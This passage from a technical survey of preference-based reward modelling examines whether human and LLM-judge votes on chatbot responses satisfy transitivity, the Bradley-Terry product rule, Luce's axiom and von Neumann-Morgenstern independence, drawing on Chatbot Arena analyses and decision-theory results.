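People often change their answers, so even someone with a strict order of preference will sometimes produce a cycle. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. People who chose their favoured response 80 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, would repeat their choice 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). If that 20 per cent error rate applied to every pair, judging each pair in a triple once would produce a cycle 16 per cent of the time, even though every person had a consistent order. This is only a rough guide to the noise, because the sample is small and participants could answer "about the same".

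Transitivity therefore has to be defined in terms of win rates. Suppose *a* beats *b* at least half the time and *b* beats *c* at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires *a* to beat *c* at least half the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires *a* to beat *c* at least as often as the smaller of the first two rates, and strong stochastic transitivity requires it to do so at least as often as the larger. If Question beats Cautious 60 per cent of the time and Cautious beats Direct 70 per cent, then Question must beat Direct at least 50 per cent of the time to satisfy the weak condition, 60 per cent to satisfy the moderate one and 70 per cent to satisfy the strong one.

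| Condition | How often Question must beat Direct |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 70% |
| Product rule | about 78% exactly |

The weak condition is enough to put the majority preferences in order. The strong condition also requires that if Question does better than Direct against one opponent, it does at least as well as Direct against any other. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review of choice experiments that found little evidence against the weak condition and plenty against the strong one. Assuming an order is therefore safer than assuming the Bradley-Terry model, which implies the strong condition.

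The weak condition is the right test if a person has one fixed order and makes mistakes less than half the time on every pair. But a person's order may change. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with a doctoral adviser who teaches in a different building on each of three days a week and always meets a student at whichever of three places is closest to that day's classroom. Over many weeks, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. The totals form a cycle even though distance gives her a transitive order every day.

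Changing orders still put a limit on the win rates. On any occasion when someone ranks *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*, that person also ranks *a* above *c*. The first two rankings must occur together with probability at least P(*a* beats *b*) + P(*b* beats *c*) − 1, so

P(*a* beats *b*) + P(*b* beats *c*) − P(*a* beats *c*) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality. With up to five options and forced choices, win rates can come from a mixture of strict orders if and only if every triple satisfies it. The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, exactly at the limit. A second adviser chooses the first place over the second 90 per cent of the time, the second over the third 90 per cent, and the first over the third only 70 per cent. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but they give 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of strict orders could produce them.

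No single score can represent the first adviser's overall choices, but a separate score for each building can. A developer who finds a cycle should therefore check whether grouping the votes by something recorded with them, such as the user's purpose or the time of day, gives a consistent order within each group. Asking each person about all three pairs in one sitting, and repeating this on other days, also helps. If a person's order changes only between sittings, their answers within a sitting will form a cycle only by error. But people may remember their first two answers and choose the third to match.

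### Whether individuals have cyclic preferences

The best-known evidence comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), which used five gambles whose chances of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in the chance of winning and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the difference was large, a rule that leads to cycles of preference.

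A preliminary session with 18 Harvard undergraduates identified eight who seemed to choose this way. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight judged every pair 20 times, with other gambles in between to make earlier choices harder to remember. The first participant chose the gamble with the larger prize 75 to 85 per cent of the time in each pair of neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15 per cent of the time. Six of the eight had win rates that violated weak stochastic transitivity, and Tversky's test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of them. One participant described the rule almost exactly but, when asked, did not think it might lead to intransitive choices, though they were not sure.

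Researchers have argued about the results from these eight people ever since. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistical test in 1985. Regenwetter and colleagues replaced the weak condition with the triangle inequality. In 2014 Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober used Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one model over another, to compare each condition with a model that allows any win rates. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work and applies a more accurate version of the 1985 test.

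| Analysis | Condition | Participants with significant or strong evidence against it, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky | weak stochastic transitivity | 5 |
| Iverson and Falmagne | weak stochastic transitivity | 1 |
| Ranyard and colleagues | weak stochastic transitivity | 3 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | triangle inequality | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | weak stochastic transitivity | 6 |
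| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | triangle inequality | 3 |

Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student judged every pair 20 times in each of three sets of gambles, two with cash prizes and one with prizes such as film rentals. Of the 54 sets of choices, two violated the triangle inequality significantly, both from the same person. At a 5 per cent false alarm rate, chance alone could produce that many. In simulations with win rates drawn at random from outside the model, their test detected the violation 77 per cent of the time.

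Ranyard and colleagues interpret the wider evidence differently. They report that, across four replications, Bayes factors give strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for over 20 per cent of participants, and against the triangle inequality for about a quarter. The disagreement is partly about method. A significance test assumes transitivity unless the data reject it, and 20 choices per pair are often too few to do so, whereas a Bayes factor compares how well transitivity and the alternative predict the data. Tversky argued that screening participants doesn't affect whether a given person's choices are intransitive, but it does mean that his eight participants can't be used to estimate how common intransitivity is. The most reasonable interpretation is that a minority of people have cyclic preferences among gambles designed to produce them. This is a reason to test for cycles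 in preferences between chatbot responses, but it doesn't show that they are common there.

Counting cycles is a poor substitute for these tests. Regenwetter and colleagues show that in an order of 102 items, reversing the preference between the top and bottom items creates 100 cycles of three, while reversing the preference between two items that are two places apart creates only one. In their experiment, two sets of choices significantly violated the triangle inequality, and one of them contained fewer cycles than twelve of the sets that did not.

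### Votes on AI output

Evidence about human judgements of AI output comes mostly from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) calculated how often each model beat each of the others in four kinds of Chatbot Arena task and in three other datasets of human votes. Four of the seven datasets contained at least one triple that violated weak stochastic transitivity. Moderate stochastic transitivity held only for Chatbot Arena's text tasks, and strong stochastic transitivity failed in every dataset. All seven still had a model that beat every other, so people can agree on the best model even when there is a cycle further down the ranking.

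In vision tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among eight image generators, B beat D 52 per cent of the time, D beat C 52 per cent and C beat B 51 per cent. These margins are so small that the one-sided test described earlier needs about 3,900 votes to establish a 52 per cent preference and about 15,500 for a 51 per cent one. For the three further datasets, Gharat and colleagues required only one comparison for each pair of models, so some win rates may come from a single vote.

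Even a firmly established cycle in these data would not show that any one person has cyclic preferences among responses. The options are whole models, different pairs of models were compared on different prompts, and the votes come from many people, whose combined votes can form a cycle even if no individual's preferences do.

Language models acting as judges are easier to test than people. Jahan and colleagues tested three on long answers and found that Gemini-2.5 produced cycles more than three times as often as GPT-4o. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which covers 20 models, more capable models were less likely to produce cycles on one set of questions (correlation −0.67). Some of the cycles came from models favouring whichever option appeared in a particular position. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces cycles in a model's choices to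 a mixture of transitive orders. A developer who uses a model in place of human annotators has to test the model's judgements separately, because its cycles and its consistency may not match theirs.

### Fitting one score to a cycle

When Direct beats Cautious, Cautious beats Referral and Referral beats Direct, each in 60 of 90 comparisons, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, as it would if annotators were indifferent. The only sign of the cycle is an excess loss of about 0.057 per comparison. The scores are equal because, in the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Each response wins 60 times against one rival and 30 times against the other, for a total of 90 wins in 180 comparisons, which is what equal scores predict. Reinforcement learning on these scores will not change the proportions in which a chatbot gives the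 three answers, even though annotators favour one answer by two to one in every pair.

The developer can still detect the difference from the votes if annotators judged all three pairs repeatedly. Doubling the total excess loss gives a standard test statistic, here 2 × 270 × 0.057, or about 31. If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty, and for annotators who tossed coins it would average about 1. Roughly 24 votes per pair would be enough to detect a cycle this strong 80 per cent of the time. A high value shows only that the scores don't fit the votes. This can also happen when preferences are transitive but break the product rule, so the developer still has to check which option the majority preferred in each pair.

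The scores also come out equal only if each pair gets the same number of votes. If annotators judged Referral against Direct only 30 times, with the same two-to-one result, the best fit would rank Direct first, Cautious second and Referral last, with gaps of 0.27. It would predict that Direct beats Referral 63 per cent of the time, but Direct actually wins 33 per cent. If nobody compared those two at all, the model would fit the remaining votes perfectly and predict that Direct wins 80 per cent of the time. Training on these scores would push the chatbot towards Direct and away from Referral, even though annotators prefer Referral by two to one, only because they judged some pairs more often than others.

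## Testing whether score gaps measure strength of preference

Preferences can pass every test of order and still not fit the Bradley-Terry model, because the model also ties the win rates of different pairs together. For any three responses,

*r*(*a*) − *r*(*c*) = [*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)] + [*r*(*b*) − *r*(*c*)].

Each score difference is a log-odds, so the log-odds for *a* against *c* must equal the log-odds for *a* against *b* plus those for *b* against *c*. The odds therefore multiply along a chain, which is the product rule.

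Suppose Question scores 1 point above Cautious in a Bradley-Terry model, and Cautious scores 0.5 above Direct. Question then beats Cautious 73 per cent of the time, with odds of 2.72 to 1, and Cautious beats Direct 62 per cent of the time, with odds of 1.65 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives 4.48 to 1, so Question has to beat Direct 82 per cent of the time. If it won only 75 per cent, the preferences would still satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but no Bradley-Terry scores could produce all three win rates.

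Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves the general version. If comparisons link all the responses, scores exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of compared pairs, and these scores are unique up to an added constant. If the responses fall into separate groups with no comparisons between them, each group has its own free constant. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) therefore defines identifiability relative to the set of compared pairs.

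Testing the product rule takes more votes than testing order. In the earlier triple, Question beats Cautious, Cautious beats Direct and Question beats Direct, all by 2 to 1, with 90 votes on each pair. Under the product rule, the log-odds for the first two pairs should add up to those for the third, but they sum to 1.39 and the third is only 0.69. With *n* votes and a win rate of *p*, the estimated log-odds for a pair have a variance of about 1/(*np*(1 − *p*)), so the discrepancy of 0.69 has a standard error of 0.39. The discrepancy is therefore 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Detecting one of this size 80 per cent of the time takes about 220 votes per pair.

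### Larger menus and near-copies

Luce's choice axiom (1959), which applies to menus of any size, requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. Each option then has a weight, and people choose it with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of the menu. If the weight is e^*r*, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula for a menu of two. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note that the classical proofs rely on the choice axiom when the data cover every menu and on the product rule when they cover every pair. Real datasets usually don't cover every menu or every pair, so the paper gives conditions for the Luce rule that apply to any collection of menus.

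The economist Gerard Debreu objected to the axiom in 1960 with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music, which later writers retold with a red bus and a blue bus. In a chatbot version, users split evenly between Direct and Referral, and the developer then adds a copy of Direct with one word changed. Users who wanted a referral still want one, so Referral should keep its half and the two versions of Direct should get a quarter each. This changes the odds of Direct against Referral from 1:1 to 1:2, whereas the axiom requires each of the three to get a third. When users compare only two responses at a time, every pair still splits evenly, so the product rule holds and pairwise comparisons can't reveal the failure.

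A slightly better copy also violates the product rule. Suppose the copy corrects a spelling mistake and users prefer it to the original 90 per cent of the time, while the choice between either version and Referral is still a matter of taste and splits evenly. The product rule would then require an even split between the two versions. The small-improvement example had the same win rates, but there the annotators could not compare Direct with Referral, so a violation alone isn't enough to tell what caused it.

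### The link between gaps and win rates

A link function converts score gaps into win rates. Bradley-Terry uses the logistic function, while the psychologist L. L. Thurstone had earlier used the normal distribution, which measures the gap in standard deviations. A 60 per cent win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.41 under the logistic link and 0.25 under the normal link, and a 99 per cent win rate corresponds to gaps of 4.60 and 2.33. The units differ, so only ratios of gaps are comparable between the two links. The gap at 99 per cent is 11.3 times the gap at 60 per cent under the logistic link and 9.2 times under the normal link.

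This difference can change a decision. Suppose one chatbot wins 99 per cent of the votes on one prompt, while its rival wins 60 per cent on each of ten others. If all eleven prompts are equally common, the same votes give the first chatbot the higher average reward under the logistic link (11.3 against 10, counting the score gap on each 60 per cent prompt as 1) but favour the rival under the normal link (9.2 against 10).

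Data near even odds can hardly distinguish the logistic link from the normal link. In the chain with win rates of 73 and 62 per cent, the logistic link predicts 81.8 per cent for the outer pair and the normal link predicts 82.3 per cent. If both win rates are 90 per cent, the predictions are 98.8 and 99.5 per cent, but checking them requires counting very rare votes for the losing response. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) avoids choosing a link by learning it along with the scores, and allows any increasing function made of straight segments.

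Even a learned link requires the same gap to produce the same win rate in every pair, and this can fail. If the link is strictly increasing, *a* beats *b* at least as often as *c* beats *d* exactly when

*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) ≥ *r*(*c*) − *r*(*d*).

Rearranging gives *r*(*a*) − *r*(*c*) ≥ *r*(*b*) − *r*(*d*), so *a* must also beat *c* at least as often as *b* beats *d*. A developer can check this condition on any four responses without choosing a link. The corrected copy of Direct fails it, because both versions split evenly with Referral and so must have equal scores under any strictly increasing link, but one beats the other 90 per cent of the time.

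### Measuring gaps without a link

Difference measurement is the branch of measurement theory that uses comparisons of gaps as data. A person might judge, for example, that Question improves on Direct by more than Direct improves on Referral. These judgements must satisfy four necessary axioms. The person's ranking of gaps must be complete and transitive. Swapping the two responses within each pair must reverse the ranking. Gaps must also add up, so that if the gap from *a* to *b* is at least as large as the gap from *a*′ to *b*′, and the gap from *b* to *c* is at least as large as the gap from *b*′ to *c*′, then the gap from *a* to *c* is at least as large as the gap from *a*′ to *c*′.

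The fourth, the Archimedean axiom, requires that enough equal steps, however small, eventually exceed any gap. The theorem also has a structural axiom, a form of solvability, which requires that whenever one gap is larger than another, some available response splits the larger gap so that one part equals the smaller gap.

These conditions let one measure quality by counting equal steps. One starts with Referral and a slightly better response, then finds a third that improves on the second by as much as the second improves on Referral, and continues in the same way. If it takes 4 steps to reach Direct and 12 to reach Question, then Question is three times as far from Referral as Direct is. Only the zero and the unit remain arbitrary, so the result is an interval scale. Comparing gaps among only four responses leaves the scores ambiguous. Equally spaced responses remove that ambiguity, but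 someone has to write them, and annotators have to recognise equal gaps.

### Related models in Chatbot Arena

Labs release language models in families of near-copies, such as dated versions of one model or several sizes from one generation. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested whether Chatbot Arena votes between such relatives obey the product rule. They used 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024, and added a multiplier *k* to the Bradley-Terry formula:

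log-odds of *i* beating *j* = *k*(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ).

The multiplier is 1 for unrelated models. A value above 1 for related models means that votes between them are more lopsided than their scores imply. Pairwise votes aren't enough to determine both the scores and a separate multiplier for every pair, so Bakshi and colleagues sorted the pairs by family before looking at any votes and fitted one multiplier for each kind of relationship.

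With ties dropped, the multipliers were 1.37 for versions of one model (95 per cent interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for sizes within a generation (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other models from the same lab (1.01 to 1.19). A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70 per cent to 76 per cent, but raises a rate of 55 per cent only to 57 per cent. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against common opponents implied 60.3 per cent.

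A simpler check, which didn't require fitting scores, gave a similar answer. Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds from direct votes between two models with the log-odds implied by their results against shared opponents. Under the product rule, the slope of the direct log-odds against the implied log-odds should be 1. It was 0.99 for unrelated models, but 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for models from one lab.

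| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| All ties kept as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Each tie counted as half a win | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Separate scores for each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Each model's first four weeks dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 2025 votes, ties dropped | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

The treatment of ties matters because related models tie more often. Voters declared a tie in 44 per cent of comparisons between versions and 43 per cent between sizes, against 35 per cent between unrelated models. Near-copies therefore tend to produce either a tie or a fairly decisive result. The multiplier for versions depends heavily on how the analysis treats ties, while the other two change little unless each tie counts as half a win. The effect isn't explained by Arena showing new models more often just after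 launch, because the multipliers persist when models get separate scores for each week, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other have a multiplier of 0.99.

The 2025 data contain about 136,000 votes on 53 newer models. The three multipliers together differ significantly from 1 (*p* = 0.004), but this dataset is too small to show that each one does separately. Pooling both periods gives multipliers of 1.35, 1.25 and 1.12. In the newer data, similar wording predicted decisive votes so well that knowing the models' families added almost nothing, whereas the family labels still helped in the older data. In both periods, similar wording or formatting was a better predictor than similar meaning.

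The correction barely affects the leaderboard, because about 89 per cent of the votes are between unrelated models. The corrected ranking has a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the original, and no two versions or sizes of the same model swap places. The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. In simulations from the fitted model, about 260 direct votes between two related models are enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. If the lab relies on votes against other models and doesn't apply the multiplier, an error of about 2.5 points remains however many votes it collects.

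Bakshi and colleagues warn against assuming that reward models have the same fault. Arena scores a model across many prompts, whereas a reward model scores a response to a given prompt. A product rule that holds on every prompt can fail once votes are pooled across prompts. The multipliers did persist when each model had separate scores for 20 topics, but topics are much broader than prompts. The most direct test used human comparisons of summaries of the same post. Pairs of summaries from the same model had a multiplier of 1.17 in the full dataset but only 1.02 in the larger of its two parts, a result Bakshi and colleagues call inconclusive.

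### Correlated noise and three-way choices

Correlated noise could explain why votes between near-copies are more decisive. Suppose a voter's liking for an answer is its model's score plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Two relatives might both give a long-winded answer to the same question, which would lower the voter's liking for both. The shared part of the noise cancels when the voter compares them, and even a small difference in score then settles more votes. If the noise has correlation ρ,

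P(*i* beats *j*) = Φ((*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ)))),

where Φ is the normal link. As ρ rises, the denominator shrinks and the win rate moves away from one half. If unrelated models have uncorrelated noise, the multiplier equals 1/√(1 − ρ), and the Arena multipliers correspond to correlations of about 0.47 for versions, 0.37 for sizes and 0.20 for models from one lab.

Ratings of several answers shown on one screen offer some independent support. In PRISM, a dataset of such ratings by 1,396 people, Bakshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 between ratings of two versions of the same model after subtracting each model's average rating, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. But only two pairs of versions were available. The Arena pattern could also arise because voters differ over features that related models share, and the votes can't separate these explanations.

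Xing proposes limited attention as a different source of uneven decisiveness. Some differences matter a lot but are hard to notice, such as a subtle error in an otherwise fluent answer. The log-odds then equal the true difference in value multiplied by the attention the comparison receives. An even split could mean either that two responses are equally good or that annotators missed what separates them, and we can't tell which by collecting more votes of the same kind. Limited attention alone doesn't fit the Arena result well, because it would probably make votes between near-copies less decisive, since near-copies are hard to tell apart.

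Pairwise comparisons cannot, in general, reveal the correlations. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that for three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations give exactly the same pairwise win rates. In the simplest case, all options have the same average, and every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations.

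Choices among three options do contain the missing information. Suppose two versions of Direct and one Referral have equal average value and equally variable noise. If all the noise is independent, people choose Referral from the three a third of the time. With a correlation of 0.47 between the two versions of Direct, Referral's share rises to 38 per cent, and as the correlation approaches 1 it approaches a half. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that three-way data determine all the averages and correlations, once one fixes the arbitrary zero and unit. Pairwise and best-of-three choices are enough, because together they give the probability of each complete ordering:

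P(*i* over *j* over *k*) = P(*j* over *k*) − P(*j* is best of the three).

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested models with correlated noise on film ratings, joke ratings and sushi rankings. The models predicted held-out preferences better when trained on three-way choices than on pairs. On one version of the Netflix data, accuracy rose from 56 to 61 per cent, but a model with independent noise also reached 61 per cent, so allowing for correlations added little there.

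Three-way choices also test Luce's axiom. Bakshi and colleagues asked four language models to judge which of two or three answers was best, 138,400 times in all. In the three-answer menus, two answers came from models A and B, and the third came from either a relative of A or an unrelated model of similar strength. With choices pooled over 200 prompts, the relative raised the log-odds of choosing B over A by 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) compared with the unrelated model, as Debreu's objection predicts. Within single prompts, the average rise was 0.03, with an interval that includes zero, though two of the four judges showed a clear effect. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, which can shift the pooled odds even if the axiom holds on each prompt. Human choices in PRISM showed a clear shift for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

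### What a misspecified fit recovers

Training returns scores even when the product rule fails. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough reward model, these are the Bradley-Terry scores whose predictions have the lowest average log loss, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. Xing shows that, near even odds, this amounts to fitting the log-odds by weighted least squares. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines a model's score as the unweighted least-squares fit, so the score has a clear meaning even if the Bradley-Terry model is false.

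The closest fit can still get the order wrong. An example adapted from Xing uses three medicine responses, with 90 votes on each pair.

| Pair | Wins for the first response, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Direct over Cautious | 54 |
| Direct over Referral | 54 |
| Cautious over Referral | 79 |

The majorities rank Direct first, Cautious second and Referral last, but Cautious has 115 wins and Direct has 108. A Bradley-Terry fit must match each response's total number of wins, so it ranks Cautious first and predicts that Cautious beats Direct 53 per cent of the time, although Direct actually wins 60 per cent of their comparisons. These preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so a single score could represent their order, but the scores produced by Bradley-Terry training do not represent it.

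When every pair gets the same number of votes, the fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the others. This average is meaningful, but it depends on which responses are in the dataset. If the developer adds an exact copy of Direct, and the 90 votes between the two copies split evenly, each copy has 153 wins and Cautious has 151. Direct moves back to first place, although nobody's preferences have changed. If the product rule held, the copy would make no difference.

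*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) uses a population of three groups with different preferences to prove that adding an exact copy of a response can change the fitted rewards. Near-copies are hard to avoid in text written by a language model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a weighted version of the training loss that limits the effect of near-copies, provided that win rates change smoothly as responses change.

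Xing also estimates how much accuracy is lost by using a single score. Least squares splits the log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part that they cannot. Near even odds, the excess loss is about one eighth of the average square of the cyclic part. For the cycle of three two-to-one majorities, where every log-odds is 0.69 and entirely cyclic, the formula gives 0.060, close to the exact 0.057.

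In 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models, Xing found a cyclic part too large to be sampling noise (*p* = 0.008). The evidence weakened when ties counted as half wins (*p* = 0.06). After a rough correction for noise, the excess loss was about 0.0009 per comparison, compared with 0.041 for the three medicine responses above. Single scores for whole models are therefore slightly inaccurate on average in Arena, though the error for a particular pair can be much larger.

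### Direct measures of strength

Even scores that obey the product rule measure only how consistently people choose one response over another, not how much the choice matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* compares correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. People might choose the corrected version nearly every time in both cases, and Bradley-Terry would then give both corrections the same score gap.

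The paper therefore measures strength by asking people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. Five labellers did this for over 25,000 comparisons, and each comparison took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than a simple vote. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on the choices alone. This shows that the amounts contain consistent information that the Bradley-Terry fit misses, though they may not measure importance correctly, since the labellers never had to pay.

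*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* also argues that the pooled amounts are too concentrated around their centre to fit the logistic assumption. This is weaker evidence because Bradley-Terry's logistic assumption applies to the noise in judgements of a single pair, whereas the pooled distribution also depends on how much the gaps vary from pair to pair.

A better test used two chatbots that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labellers to judge each chatbot as a whole. Training on the stated amounts favoured the chatbot labellers preferred in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on the stated amounts was right 92 per cent of the time, and training on choices 33 per cent.

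A developer can also use information about preference strength without treating it as an exact quantity. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and trains the reward model to put its score gaps in the same order. The paper cites a 1955 theorem by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet, under which such rankings can determine the scores up to a choice of zero and unit.

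The results depend on where the ranking comes from. In tests on MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements per comparison, ranking by agreement among annotators raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Ranking by whether annotators called their own preference slight or clear added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. But agreement among annotators is a win rate, so the 3.0-point gain doesn't show that the model has learned how much each improvement matters.

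Response times didn't help on MultiPref, perhaps because annotators also had to answer other questions. They were more informative in a simpler task that Xing analysed, where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference, but the average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when they differed most. That task had a correct answer, so it is only indirect evidence about preferences between chatbot responses.

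Stated amounts have to pass the tests of difference measurement too. If a labeller would pay 2 dollars to replace Referral with Direct and 3 dollars to replace Direct with Cautious, they should be willing to pay 5 dollars to replace Referral with Cautious. A developer can check this by collecting all three amounts from the same labeller.

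## Testing independence when rewards are averaged over outputs

Even correct score gaps between responses don't determine which chatbot people would prefer. A chatbot draws its responses at random, so training selects a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected reward, the average of the responses' scores weighted by those probabilities. If a policy could always give the best response, the order of the scores would be enough to identify that policy. In practice, developers penalise policies that drift far from the original model, so training has to compare mixtures of good and bad responses by their average scores.

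### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 when averaging represents a person's preferences. Their theorem concerns lotteries, and a policy's responses to a single prompt form a lottery. A mixture of two policies follows one of them with some probability and the other the rest of the time. The theorem has four axioms. Preferences among policies must satisfy completeness and transitivity, along with two further conditions for any policies *p*, *q* and *s*:

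- Mixture independence: *p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if a mixture of *p* and *s* is at least as good as a mixture of *q* and *s* in the same proportions.
- Continuity: if *p* is at least as good as *q* and *q* is at least as good as *s*, then some mixture of *p* and *s* is exactly as good as *q*.

A preference satisfies all four if and only if each response *y* has a utility *u*(*y*) such that

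*p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if Σ *p*(*y*)*u*(*y*) ≥ Σ *q*(*y*)*u*(*y*).

The utilities are unique up to a positive linear transformation, *au* + *b* with *a* positive, so they lie on an interval scale. Lambert describes this theorem as the designer's theoretical justification for building reward functions from preferences. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which gives a computer-checked proof of the theorem, notes that independence is often the most controversial axiom.

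The medicine responses show where the proof needs independence. Suppose a user likes Question best and Referral least. By continuity, some mixture of the two is exactly as good as Direct, say 60 per cent Question and 40 per cent Referral, and another is as good as Cautious, say 80 per cent Question and 20 per cent Referral. We can then set the utilities at 1 for Question, 0.8 for Cautious, 0.6 for Direct and 0 for Referral.

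Now take a policy that gives Direct half the time and Cautious half the time. Independence lets us replace Direct with its equivalent mixture, because the other half of the policy stays the same. It then lets us replace Cautious in the same way, which gives

½(0.6 Question + 0.4 Referral) + ½(0.8 Question + 0.2 Referral) = 0.7 Question + 0.3 Referral.

The policy is therefore worth 0.7, the average of 0.6 and 0.8. Without independence, we couldn't make these replacements, because the value of a response might depend on what else the policy could have produced.

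Win rates between single responses may not agree with these utilities. The Bradley-Terry scores for the medicine responses, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are 0.33 for Direct and 0.67 for Cautious. Under these scores, a policy split evenly between Question and Referral, worth 0.5, is better than always giving Direct. The user above has the opposite preference because Direct is worth 0.6 to them, even though their utilities put the four responses in the same order as the scores.

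### Ranking whole chatbots

A chatbot answers many prompts, so a developer also has to weigh an improvement on one against a loss on another. The version of the theorem in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* covers this case, since the same four axioms are equivalent to ranking whole language models by

Σ π(*y*|*x*)*r*(*x*,*y*), summed over all prompts *x* and responses *y*.

Two reward functions represent the same preference exactly when

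*r*₁(*x*,*y*) = *a* *r*₂(*x*,*y*) + *b*(*x*), with *a* positive.

The constant *b*(*x*) can differ between prompts, because every model must respond to each prompt and so receives the same constant for it. But the multiplier *a* must be the same for all prompts. Doubling the rewards on medical prompts alone would change how much improvements on those prompts count relative to improvements on other prompts.

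Votes that record only which response is better can't determine these relative weights. The paper proves that no algorithm using such votes can always select the best available model. Suppose model A gives the better answer to a medical question and model B gives the better answer to a spelling question. One developer values the medical improvement at 100 and the spelling improvement at 0.2. Another, who runs a proofreading service, values them at 1 and 5. Both developers prefer the same response to each prompt, so they produce identical votes. An algorithm that uses only the votes must choose the same model for both, so one of them will get the wrong model.

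Training does make trade-offs of this kind. The paper reports the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on votes without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27 per cent of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with.

The proof treats each vote as an error-free record of which response is better. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that noisy choices can carry information about strength of preference through the win rate. But most comparisons have only one vote, and even a well-measured win rate reflects how consistently people choose rather than how much the choice matters.

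Cardinal feedback, which records how large an improvement is as well as its direction, can supply the weights for prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves that a reward model fitted to enough reports of what labellers would pay for improvements will select the best available model. The proof assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the labeller and that preferences satisfy the four axioms. Independence is one of these axioms, so stated payments can't correct for preferences that violate it.

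The paper also trained chatbots on both kinds of feedback. In a simulation where an existing reward model supplied the true preferences, training on exact reward gaps achieved more in 2,000 steps than training on votes did in over 14,000. The simulation favours training on gaps, because human labellers can't report them exactly. When the training used the amounts human labellers said they would pay, it produced a model that ranked held-out responses about as well as the vote-trained one (52 per cent correct against 51). When each comparison was weighted by the stated payment, the payment-trained model scored 57 per cent and the vote-trained one 53 per cent. The payment-trained model did worse on differences of style (56 per cent correct against 67), as one would expect if labellers would pay little for style.

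### Rewards over several steps

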